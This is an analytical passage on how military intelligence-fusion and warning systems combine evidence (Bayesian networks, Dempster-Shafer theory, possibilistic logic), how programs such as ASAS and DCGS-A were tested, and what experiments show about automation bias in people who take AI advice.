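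*Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models* (Ben-Bassat, 2013), a paper based on work from the 1980s, makes the search for such dependencies a separate step in situation assessment. Ben-Bassat says analysts should integrate new findings with old ones rather than add them, to avoid "artificial compounding of redundant information". He notes that several findings can also mean more together than the sum of each alone. For example, a bridge-laying vehicle and a fuel dump might each be routine but be suspicious side by side.

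His design also lets middle-level officers enter a summarised judgement directly if they can't or would rather not give its basis. This suits the way staffs work and may protect a secret source. But someone who receives two such summaries can't tell whether both are based on the same photograph.

### Networks assembled for each situation

A Bayesian network applies Bayes' theorem to many connected variables. Each variable is a node, and the links carry tables of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of road repairs if the enemy is preparing an attack. In Ben-Bassat's military example, boulder size and soil type affect whether tanks can cross the ground, which affects the tactics the enemy may choose. When a report sets the value of one node, the program updates the others.

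Such a network can also represent innocent explanations. Ben-Bassat gives the example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. After the alarm sounds, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, even though nobody has observed anything about burglars. Researchers call this "explaining away".

A flood can explain away road repairs in the same way. Suppose the road is flood-damaged on one day in twelve. If no attack is in preparation, engineers work on it on half of the flood-damaged days and 1% of the others. If an attack is in preparation, they work on it on 90% of days, whether or not it is flood-damaged. A sighting of engineers then puts the probability of an attack at just under 2%, as before. News of a flood cuts this to about 0.2%, while confirmation that there was no flood raises it to about 8%, more than forty times as high. The 1983 rules could not take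 flooding into account, but a network can if its builders included it.

No single network fits a changing number of units, so Laskey and Mahoney stored knowledge in small pieces called network fragments. One covers what an SA-6 missile battery is doing and how long it will stay where it is. Others cover how well a location suits the battery's mission and its current activity. As reports arrive, a program copies fragments, assigns each copy to a particular battery and time, and joins the copies where they share a variable.

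If a photograph shows a unit of unknown type, the program can retrieve separate fragments for each possible type. A variable such as radar mode takes the value "not applicable" for any type without radar. The designer also specifies how separate influences on a variable combine, so different fragments can use different formulas.

In such a network, a prediction is a probability attached to a node. It becomes evidence only when somebody observes the predicted event, so the program can't count its own forecasts as reports. However, the network will still double count evidence if the designer leaves out a link between two reports that share a source.

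Before doing any of this arithmetic, the program must match each report to a unit, a step called data association. Mistakes here affect everything that follows. If one battery moves twice and the program treats its three radar reports as three batteries, it may infer a regiment that doesn't exist. Laskey and Mahoney designed the fragments to support data association, but their paper doesn't solve it. They had built a library of fragments and a simplified version of the joining process, and they report no test of that process's accuracy.

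Their approach grew into multi-entity Bayesian networks, which combine such fragments with formal logic. Park and Laskey's simple example uses the speed of an approaching target to estimate whether the threat to a piece of critical infrastructure is high or low. The same fragments can generate a network for one target at three moments, or for many targets. Two decades after the first fragments, Park and Laskey still describe building a model for a new application as challenging. Someone has to supply the conditional probabilities, and for rare events such as invasions many will be expert guesses. The characteristic failure of Bayesian networks is that correct arithmetic makes these guesses look precise.

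### Dempster-Shafer theory and Zadeh's example

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting users assign belief to a group of possibilities. A sonar operator who hears a diesel engine can assign 0.7 to "some kind of diesel submarine" and the remaining 0.3 to "any vessel", without dividing the 0.7 among classes of submarine. These amounts, called masses, add up to 1.

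To combine two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and assigns the product to whatever the two groups have in common:

> m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over every B and C whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − K)

The conflict, K, is the sum of the products for which B and C have nothing in common. Dividing by 1 − K discards the conflict and scales up the remaining products so that their total is again 1.

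In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published an objection to this last step. His example usually involves two doctors disagreeing about a patient, but it applies equally to identifying a ship. Suppose one source assigns 0.99 to "destroyer" and 0.01 to "submarine", while another assigns 0.99 to "merchant ship" and 0.01 to "submarine". They overlap only on "submarine", where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, so the combined value for "submarine" is 0.0001 ÷ (1 − 0.9999) = 1, which is certainty in something both sources rated nearly impossible.

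One can defend this result. If the first source correctly rules out a merchant ship and the second correctly rules out a destroyer, only a submarine is left. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if these figures are the likelihoods and the three possibilities start out equally likely. On this view the rule is sound, and the mistake was to enter zero for something that could be true. But wartime sources do make such mistakes, and a commander would probably rather know when they conflict.

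Horizon, an Australian prototype, was designed with this objection in mind. Mansell (2013), in *A Target Classification Decision Aid*, describes it as it stood in the late 1990s. It helped a submarine's sonar team classify contacts using sound, radar, periscope sightings and intelligence. Its knowledge base had sixteen linked sets of possibilities, such as country, speed and number of diesel engines. It linked the Oberon class of submarine, for instance, to Australia and Canada, two diesels, one propeller shaft and a speed of 17 knots. Mansell chose evidence theory because it dealt naturally with information at different levels of detail, though he didn't claim that probability theory was unable to handle the problem.

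Horizon dealt with Zadeh's objection mainly by discounting each source before combining it with the others. Users rated a source as certain, probable or possible, and the program moved 0%, 20% or 40% of its belief, respectively, to "any of these". Mansell also tried a rule by Philippe Smets, which assigns the conflict to an "unknown" category instead of rescaling the result. The table applies both methods to the example above.

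| Possibility | Source 1 | Source 2 | Dempster's rule | Dempster's rule after 20% discounts | Smets's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Merchant ship | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Submarine | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Any of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 |

Discounting leads to the sensible conclusion here that the contact is probably a destroyer or a merchant ship, and that the evidence doesn't show which. However, if the user rates both sources as certain, the discount is zero and the system gives Zadeh's result again. Mansell mentions a debate about whether "certain" should carry a small discount, such as 5%. In this example, a 5% discount would lower the figure for the submarine from 100% to about 1%.

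Discounting also makes weak evidence weaker, so the result may be inconclusive. Mansell suggests training operators to discount by default and to run the fusion again without discounting when the result is inconclusive. This seems risky because it removes the protection when the evidence is thin, and an operator under pressure may keep whichever run gives a clear answer.

Smets's rule leaves the conflict visible, but the user has to interpret it. Mansell lists three possible meanings of a high "unknown" value: the sources conflict, the vessel isn't in the database, or the vessel is disguising its signature. A submarine's captain would need to respond quite differently to each.

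Operators remained largely responsible for avoiding double counting. Horizon depended on them to recognize when two reports rested on the same observation, and included a separate formula for reports they suspected of being related. Mansell argues that earlier successes with evidence theory imply that users were identifying dependent reports, or that the ones they missed had little effect. That is weak support, since a system can succeed on cases where the problem never arises. He also concedes that independence is often hard to judge for intelligence reports, especially when nobody knows what they are based on. His team had tried Horizon only on a limited set of synthetic data.

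### Possibilistic logic and the order of battle

Possibilistic logic relies on ranking more than on measurement. Each statement has a degree of necessity, which expresses how far the available knowledge implies it. If A and B together imply C, the update is:

> certainty of C = the larger of (its previous certainty) and (the smallest of the certainties of A, B and the rule)

In this method, an argument is as strong as its weakest part, and a conclusion is as strong as the best single argument for it. If premise A has a strength of 0.8, premise B 0.6 and the rule connecting them to the conclusion 0.7, the argument has a strength of 0.6. Ten reports that each support a conclusion at 0.3 still support it at only 0.3 when combined. This makes the method resistant to repeated rumours, but it also means that ten independent reports of equal strength count for no more than one.

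SEFIR, a French prototype partly funded by the defence ministry, used this logic to work out an enemy's formation from scattered observations. Monai and Chehire (2013), in *Possibilistic Assumption based Truth Maintenance System, Validation in a Data Fusion Application*, present a version from the early 1990s. One of its rules, in paraphrase, is:

> IF observers report three tank sections on the same route within an hour, THEN the sections may belong to the same tank company.

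SEFIR built companies from sections, then battalions, regiments and divisions. If four sections appear, more than one grouping of three is possible, and two groupings that share a section can't both be right. At each level, SEFIR tracked which hypotheses conflicted, ranked the combinations that didn't, and passed the best few to the next level. It scored compact companies higher than scattered ones, as an expert would. The operator could choose how many alternatives to keep. Keeping fewer saved time but increased the risk of dropping the correct grouping early.

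The logic overstates the certainty of long chains of inference. If each of the four steps from section to division has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole chain has only a 41% chance of being right. Under the weakest-link rule, the conclusion still has a certainty of 0.8. SEFIR's scoring had a related flaw, since a unit's score did not reflect how complete its sub-units were. Monai and Chehire acknowledge this and say they kept the old criteria to compare the new version with its predecessor.

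SEFIR could also count units twice. Each intelligence officer watched his own route, so the designers assumed that no two officers would report the same unit. A company that changed roads between two observers would break this assumption. The program also added a duplicate company if an officer reported a whole company whose sections it had already grouped. The designers planned to fix this.

The designers tested both versions on one scenario, with reports from three officers over six hours. The earlier version's second-best answer was only part of its best one, while the new version offered real alternatives and more compact formations. The new version therefore did better by the designers' own criteria. They did not compare its answers with a known enemy formation, so the test is closer to verification than to validation.

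### The threat actor model as a prior

SEFIR could propose only formations that its rules about enemy doctrine allowed. In Bayesian terms, every other formation had a prior probability of zero, which no number of reports could raise.

A threat actor model usually has a less extreme effect, but it still influences the answer before the first report arrives. With the error rates used earlier, one report gives a 1.8% probability of attack if the prior is 1 in 1,000, and 67% if it is 1 in 10. Two analysts can therefore reason correctly from the same report and reach very different estimates. A high prior is legitimate if there is good evidence for it. But if the analyst chose 1 in 10 because of last week's troop movements, entering those movements again as reports would count the same evidence twice.

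The model also determines what counts as evidence. Suppose the neighbour's army holds an exercise every spring, whether or not it is preparing an attack. The exercise should then leave the probability of an attack unchanged. But an analyst whose threat model describes exercises as cover for attacks may enter it as three times as likely before an attack. Five neutral events misjudged in this way, and treated as independent, raise the probability from 0.1% to about 20%. Each event seems to confirm the model, although the model produced the whole increase. The weights in VRYAN, the KGB's computer model of a surprise nuclear attack, raise the same problem.

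Bayes' theorem provides a partial safeguard, because if a report raises the probability of an attack, its absence must lower it. With the figures above, a day without a report lowers the probability from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Separate if-then rules have no such constraint. One rule may count heavy radio traffic as a sign of attack, while another counts radio silence as a sign of concealment. Both could be reasonable only if normal traffic counts against an attack.

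Separating what the enemy usually does from what it can do is one way to limit the model's influence. David Noble of Engineering Research Associates proposed this for the timing of attacks in the Joint Directors of Laboratories' *1988 Tri-Service Data Fusion Symposium Technical Proceedings* (1988). His program gave two time ranges for each event, a narrow one based on typical tactics and a wide one based on limits such as fuel and speed. In his example, Soviet aircraft are hunting an American carrier. After the first report, the program predicts a missile launch between 18:00 and 19:00 but shows that a much earlier one is physically possible. The launch comes at 15:22, more than two and a half hours before a commander with only the typical range would have expected it.

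A Lockheed test system described in the same volume used doctrine in two ways. One component looked for matches between messages and units that broke certain constraints, including doctrinal ones, and had the program process those messages again. Reprocessing can correct real mistakes, but it can also remove the first sign that an enemy is doing something new and leave a picture that seems to confirm the doctrine. Another component compared the complete picture with doctrine and reported any discrepancies to the analyst, which is safer because the analyst can see the mismatch.

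James Antonisse and Karl Keller of MITRE tried to make a program test its own assumptions. Each rule had a score, which they called its wealth. A rule lost wealth when it fired and regained it if later reports matched the resulting predictions. In their invented example, false reports of movement lead the program to infer an armoured unit where there is only artillery. The predictions for an armoured unit fail, the rules behind them lose wealth, and the program switches to the correct answer.

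But they warn that rules could also form a "self-supporting cycle of predictions", and that searching for such cycles would take an impractical amount of computing. A source's wealth did not indicate its reliability either. By the end of the example, the source of the false reports had more wealth than the two accurate sources.

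## Tests of the systems: what has been validated and what has not

To validate a fusion system, testers need to compare its output with an independent standard, ideally a record of where enemy units actually were and what they were doing. The usual methods differ mainly in where that standard comes from.

| Method | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-base check | Search the rules for contradictions, loops and conditions that can never hold | Rules that are consistent but false |
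| Comparison with experts | Give the program and human analysts the same data | Errors that both make |
| Historical replay | Feed in the reports from a past crisis and see when the program would have warned | Hindsight in the rules; reports that nobody kept |
| Simulation or exercise | Invent an enemy whose every move they know | Anything the scenario's writers didn't think of |
| Field trial | Have ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions | Rare events; the truth, if the enemy is real |

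Checking a rule base for contradictions is verification rather than validation. It needs no knowledge of the enemy, so it is easy to do but not very informative. In the 1983 warning program, a check could find two rules that respond to the same reports, one by switching an indicator on and the other by switching it off. Sixty rules make 1,770 pairs, and the 1,500 rules that MITRE wanted for ANALYST would make more than a million. A computer can check the pairs quickly, but some contradictions appear only when several rules fire in sequence.

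### HASP and SIAP against two sonar analysts

Between December 1976 and March 1978, MITRE compared HASP/SIAP with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments at an acoustic research centre run by DARPA (formerly ARPA). Nii and colleagues quote MITRE's conclusions.

In the first experiment, the program had to detect and classify ships using data derived from real events at sea. MITRE found that irrelevant data didn't confuse it and that it did about as well as an expert, "for this restricted ocean scene". The second experiment used several arrays of microphones and covered three hours, and MITRE judged the program's account of the scene as good as the first analyst's and more thorough than the second's. The third tested SIAP's automatic extraction of lines from the sound. The program's description was very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more contacts.

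The comparison alone could not show whether the extra contacts were ships that the analysts had missed or ships that didn't exist. A later experiment traced them to the sponsor's signal-processing program, which split broad lines. According to the team, its rules for regrouping them essentially eliminated the problem.

These results are fairly strong because the data came from the ocean, while Horizon, RUM and ANALYST had only simulated or synthetic data. But two analysts are a small sample, and they differed enough that the program outperformed one and only matched the other. Nii and colleagues also quote verdicts rather than counts of correctly classified ships, which would have been more useful. In their acknowledgements, they credit the program with outperforming its own experts, which goes further than the rough equality MITRE reported.

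### ANALYST and an enemy that obeys the rules

MITRE's slides in the Intelligence Research & Development Council's trip report give figures for ANALYST. With 35% sensor coverage, the program located over 70% of the active enemy battalions, and on average half of its estimates fell within 750 metres of the true position. With 20% coverage, it still located more than half of the battalions. However, it tracked the individual movements of only 15% of regimental and battalion command posts.

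These scores come from the simulation in which every unit followed doctrine, so they show that ANALYST's rules fit the doctrine but not whether they fit an enemy. If both the simulation and the rules wrongly assume that a regiment keeps its artillery within four kilometres of its headquarters, the simulated regiment puts its guns there, ANALYST finds them there, and the score goes up.

The test conditions were also favorable in other ways, with sensors always available and ideal communications. The results also omit how many battalions ANALYST reported that weren't there. Without that count, the share of real battalions it located is not enough to judge its accuracy, because a program that reported a battalion at every possible position would have located all of them.

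Simulation is still useful because the testers know the true situation and can discard a program that fails even when the enemy behaves as expected. To learn more from it, they would need to let someone who hadn't worked on the program's rules control the enemy and break doctrine freely.

### The All-Source Analysis System

The US Army's All-Source Analysis System (ASAS) was a truck-mounted system that processed intelligence from every type of source at corps and division headquarters. The Army had spent $1.4 billion on the first version when GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed it. GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1994) describes an operational test by the 1st Cavalry Division in September 1992.

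Members of the division said they had found 350 software problems in earlier exercises and that nobody had corrected them before the test. They therefore shut off several key functions. One was the automatic correlation of reports on unidentified enemy units, because the software had mistaken three regiments for one. A commander who trusted that picture could have prepared for only a third of the force he faced. Switching it off was sensible, but the test then produced no error rate for correlation, which is central to fusion and was the function that most needed testing.

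Most of the criteria for success depended on the opinions of a panel. The Army had planned for nine members, each with 15 to 20 years' experience in military intelligence or operations, but only three of the actual members had any background in intelligence, with six years between them. The Army's testers still concluded that the system was neither effective nor suitable for use. Because the test was so lenient, this failure is much stronger evidence than a pass would have been.

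The Army revised the software and held a demonstration in April 1993. GAO's auditors watched it and noted that the system had to handle fewer messages than in the 1992 test. The operators were instructors and soldiers chosen to train others. In technical tests that spring, people had to do some steps by hand to avoid incorrect automatic results. The Defense Department still considered the system good enough to issue to two units for further evaluation. GAO recommended testing the corrections before fielding the system. It lists that recommendation as closed and not implemented, and notes that the Army had already replaced the equipment.

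Troops in Europe were meanwhile using a much cheaper workstation called Warrior. It lacked the automatic features of ASAS, but users told GAO that it performed adequately without them. One corps rated it faster and more accurate than any system it had used before. This suggests that users did not value automatic correlation most, but the Army had not fully tested Warrior, and satisfied users may not know how often a system misleads them. In a later audit, special operations forces similarly told GAO that software from the company Palantir was highly effective, according to Stars and Stripes' *GAO report conflicts with Army over battlefield intelligence system*.

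Demonstrations provided little evidence that the systems gave an accurate picture of the enemy. *ASAS in Operation*, by Fallon, the chief intelligence sergeant in the Army office responsible for ASAS, describes one from September 1995 in which soldiers created data by hand for sensors that the exercise could not simulate. Fallon reports that the intelligence teams performed every intended function, but those functions were exchanging products and connecting to other systems, so performing them did not show whether the picture of the enemy was right.

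A new ASAS workstation handled simulated messages without major problems during development, according to *All Source Analysis System (ASAS)*, part of the 1998 annual report of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing. But in a user test in June 1997, it processed only about 20% of real message traffic, and the Army did not field it. DOT&E concluded that testers should always include a sample of real messages.

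### DCGS-A in the laboratory and the field

Tests of the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), the successor to ASAS, show how much a result can depend on the setting. DOT&E's *DCGS-A* (2012) compares two tests of the same version. In the 2011 laboratory test, a single secured door connected the top-secret part of the system to the rest, and DOT&E judged the system mature enough to enter production. In the 2012 field test, barbed wire and guarded entrances separated the two parts. Most reports arrived on the less secret side, while the fusion software ran on the top-secret side. DOT&E rated the system ineffective, mainly because analysts struggled to bring the data and the software together.

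The Army then removed the top-secret part, and in December 2012 the Pentagon approved deployment of the rest. The removed part had contained the semi-automated fusion software, so users had to do more of the fusion by hand. DOT&E considered the new release at least as good as the systems already in service.

DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) reports a much more informative test, held at Fort Bliss, Texas, in May 2015. Testers wrote ten storylines, including a bomb factory, an assassination plot and an invasion. They planted matching reports, images and intercepted messages in a database with terabytes of other material, some of it disguised intelligence from real wars. A brigade then had to find the clues and work out what the enemy was doing. Part of the opposing force was live and could depart from the script, which reduced the circularity that weakened ANALYST's results.

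The brigade did well against insurgents. It destroyed the bomb factory so quickly that the enemy set up a second one and later a third. It discovered that insurgents planned to kill a local mayor, but its commander gave other operations priority and didn't intervene. Against conventional forces, the brigade tracked the movement of troops and equipment but sometimes attributed them to the wrong unit. For a while it mistook another unit for the enemy's reserve and misjudged the reserve's strength and location. A tool for tracking enemy strength showed some units with losses of more than 100%.

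DOT&E rated the system effective, but the evidence is uneven. Test data confirm the expected intelligence work in all five insurgent stories but in only two of the five conventional ones. In one of the other three, the two sides never carried out the planned operation. Only 61 of the 113 planned measures had enough data for a quantitative evaluation, and these included none of the key measures of fusion, such as the percentage of reports that the system correlated correctly. In 2014, DOT&E had already noted that the Army's evaluators were not yet using data from an earlier test to assess key measures.

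DOT&E therefore inferred from the brigade's success that correlation had worked well enough. That is a reasonable judgement of the brigade and the software together, but the brigade had trained intensively, and good analysts can make up for poor correlation. The test had no second live brigade using older tools, so nobody knows how many of the planted stories such a brigade would have found. Planted stories also can't show how often users would report a plot that doesn't exist.

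The rating also provides hardly any evidence about automated threat assessment, because the test covered a tool for fusion and part of situation assessment. DCGS-A was required to help convert and correlate reports and find relationships among people, units and places. The brigade's analysts used its displays when they judged the enemy's intentions and likely courses of action, but they made those judgements themselves.

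The brigade believed that DCGS-A was sending inaccurate target locations to the artillery, but the software may not have been the cause. DOT&E suspected delay or bad reports but lacked the true locations needed to confirm this. In 91 usable records, the median delay between receiving a report and sending a target message was about 30 minutes, during which a vehicle moving at 20 km/h covers ten kilometres. The reports also had a daily median error of one to two kilometres before they reached DCGS-A.

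The Air Force had tested less of its own version of DCGS. Only three of the eight component programs had been through operational testing by fiscal year 2017, according to Inside Defense's *Operational test report criticizes DCGS intel processing, cybersecurity*.

### Why warnings resist validation

In the 2015 test, testers could plant a bomb factory and see whether anyone found it. They can't stage a real invasion. They can replay past ones, but the experts who write the rules usually know how those crises ended and may have set the thresholds to match. Archives are also more likely to keep reports that turned out to matter, so a replay contains fewer irrelevant reports than the original analysts faced. A fair replay would use crises that the experts had set aside before writing any rules, including many that ended without an attack, but there are too few comparable invasions to set many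 aside.

The small number of attacks limits what even a perfect record can prove. If a program makes an error in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without one is:

> chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that would give a clean record a 5% chance of occurring. For n independent trials, this limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1%. The approximation is poor when n is small, so the table uses the full formula.

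| Attacks in the test, all detected | Share of attacks the program might still miss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if the Fort Bliss brigade had clearly succeeded in all ten stories and the stories had been independent, the true failure rate could have been as high as 26%.

Quiet days are easier to collect, but they don't solve the problem. A program that runs for 300 quiet days without a false alarm could still raise one on 1% of such days, or three or four times a year. If an attack is in preparation on one day in 1,000, then at that rate only about one alarm in eleven would be right, even if the program never missed an attack. The real uncertainty is greater because the days aren't independent, since a week-long exercise produces seven days of very similar reports.

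A correct warning can also look like a false alarm. Suppose the aid warns that tanks are coming to the ford, the commander reinforces the ford, and the neighbour notices and calls off the attack. The record would contain a warning but no attack. If the developers count this as a false alarm and raise the threshold, they will make the program worse by penalising it for a correct warning. The neighbour's archives might settle the question decades later, but they may never be opened.

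Test results can also become outdated when an adversary adapts. An army that learns the program treats empty barracks as a warning sign can leave some men behind to make the barracks look occupied, and the program's earlier record is then a poor guide to its future performance.

### Testing trained models and language models

To test a trained model, developers normally set aside labelled examples that they did not use in training and count the correct detections, misses and false alarms. This can measure recognition of bulldozers or missile launchers quite well if the examples are independent of one another and resemble the places where soldiers will use the model. If 300 pictures come from three drone flights over one valley, they share the same light, season and terrain, and may count as little more than three trials under the rule of three.

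CSET suggests that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable for threat assessment, where examples are scarce, because they can draw on a richer understanding of the context.

Language models are even harder to test. Two different summaries of the same reports may both be acceptable, so testers need experts or another model to grade them, and the grader can be wrong. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, so testers need to run each case several times. Replaying a past crisis works particularly badly because the model's training text probably includes histories of that crisis, and the model may simply recall the outcome. Testers can use events from after the model's training or invent new crises, but an invented crisis again tests the model against the scenario writer's idea of the enemy.

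Publicity about recent military experiments has emphasised speed. *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack From 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds* (Osborn, 2026) quotes a member of the team behind three US Air Force experiments in 2025, the last called DASH-3. The team wanted to know whether AI was ready, whether industry had usable tools, and how good those tools were. The team member says all the hypotheses "turn out to be true", with varying levels of improvement from tools such as language models. The time saving in the headline would matter a great deal in combat, but its value depends on how many of the ten-second answers are wrong.

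### Maven and the effect of updates

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses Maven and that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. There is much less public evidence about its accuracy. The Pentagon inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* examined how the agency that analyses satellite imagery for US forces adopted the system. Its public entry shows one open recommendation, but the findings and the recommendation are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the recommendation concerns accuracy, training or paperwork. Some secrecy is justified, since an adversary could use a list of Maven's errors to hide from it.

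DOT&E says in the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". It wants to use more simulation and continuously check it against physical tests. Those checks matter because a simulated enemy could repeat ANALYST's circularity on a larger scale. But physical tests can check a sensor's range far more easily than an adversary's intentions.

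The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, says in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff by more than half in May 2025, and that the office's oversight list lost 99 programs. Legis1 reports that the changes affected oversight of 173 weapon programs.

Updates require more testing. Retraining can change every weight in a model, so results for the old version apply to the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Testers can rerun the old cases, but the average may hide a serious loss in detecting one type of target. Suppose a test set has 900 trucks and 100 missile launchers. The old version finds 810 trucks and 90 launchers, and the new one finds 870 trucks and 60 launchers. Overall detection has risen from 90% to 93%, but detection of launchers has fallen from 90% to 60%.

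After the 2012 field test, DOT&E recommended that the Army conduct operational tests of every DCGS-A release it meant to deploy. For today's software, DOT&E plans to collect data from systems in use and to have diagnostics built into them. CSET similarly recommends certifying units regularly and recording system flaws and user mistakes. Operational use could supply far more cases than any exercise, but someone still has to find out which of the system's answers were right. A unit that could check ten independent cases a day would need a month to reach 300, and by then a supplier that updates its model monthly would have replaced the version that produced them.

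## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Even a well-tested aid can do harm if users accept its mistakes, and it does little good if they ignore its correct answers. To measure both errors, experimenters give people a task and an aid that is sometimes wrong, then record when people follow its advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described one of the best-known experiments of this kind in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flying task that included monitoring instruments. Some had the help of a computer that was very reliable but not perfect, and they did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the computer failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

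In a warning system, errors of omission are harder to catch than errors of commission, because an aid that misses an attack puts nothing on the screen for anyone to question. But the recent military experiments have dealt mainly with commission, which is easier to test because the experimenter only has to show someone a recommendation and see what they do with it.

### How to score reliance

Suppose an aid labels 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right. Three invented users treat its advice differently:

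| User | Aid's errors accepted | Aid's errors caught | Correct calls lost | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 7 | 3 | 27 | 66 |
| Rejects 12, mostly doubtful ones | 2 | 8 | 4 | 94 |

The user who rejects 30 of the aid's answers looks more careful than the one who accepts them all, but makes far more errors. To be more accurate than the aid, a user needs a way to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, such as a clear view of the aircraft.

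The table counts all mistakes equally, but a commander wouldn't. If all 100 recommendations were for strikes, rejecting 30 at random would prevent three wrong strikes and miss 27 real targets. That is better than accepting all 100 only if a wrong strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target, and in that case rejecting all 100 would be better still. Rejecting many recommendations can therefore be reasonable when wrong strikes would kill many civilians, even if the aid is usually right.

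Many experiments have people answer first, then see the advice, then decide whether to change their answer. This allows two separate scores:

> over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ cases where the person was right and the aid was wrong
>
> under-reliance = correct advice refused ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the aid was right

Both scores should exclude cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start, because there was no disagreement to resolve. Even then, the scores can be unfair to an individual. Someone who can't see the aircraft and defers to an aid that is right 90% of the time has made a sensible choice, even when the aid turns out to be wrong.

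### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds.

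In most of these rounds, a "team member" then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did not consistently prefer human or machine advisers. When the advisers had extensive testing, participants changed their answers more often for the human than for the algorithm, but when the advisers were still in training, they did so more often for the algorithm. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, while those who had got none right did so over 25% of the time when the adviser was an AI.

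Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those at the top. They interpret this as algorithm aversion among people who know almost nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and more balanced reliance among those who know a lot. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand.

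The curve does appear in their data, but the measure doesn't fully support these labels. It records whether people changed their answers, not whether they were right to, so the rates alone don't show that 25% is excessive or that 16% is well calibrated.

It is also hard to say how often participants should have deferred to the advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, about what they would get by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to a well-tested adviser, but the researchers randomised whether this advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time, no better than a guess. Participants had little chance of finding this out, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds, before they saw any advice.

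Horowitz and Kahn report one result on accuracy, for people who did poorly in practice. When these people changed their answers after AI advice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps, though it leaves out everyone who refused good advice. Few participants were also near the top of the index of AI background. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

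People with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to follow an algorithm if it was described as extensively tested. The description made much less difference to people with below-average trust. An armed force that validates an aid thoroughly and publishes the results may therefore still find that sceptical officers ignore it.

### Cadets and civilians

Members of the public may behave differently from soldiers, so Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

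The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, while the amount of testing made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was human or AI had no significant effect on either group.

To study mistakes, Kahn and colleagues took only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice for themselves. The labels in this table describe what they counted:

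| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change answer after correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third algorithm aversion. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians but just as averse to algorithms.

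The conclusion about automation bias is fairly well supported. The percentages in the table are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. They probably started with the right answer more often, so they had more chances to be misled by wrong advice.

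The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative, because they almost certainly include people who already agreed with the AI. Each of the 702 civilians had five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of all rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the table, so Kahn and colleagues don't seem to have removed the cases of agreement. If the advice was correct in about half of those rounds, both groups kept their answers around 90% of the time, but many of these people had no reason to change them.

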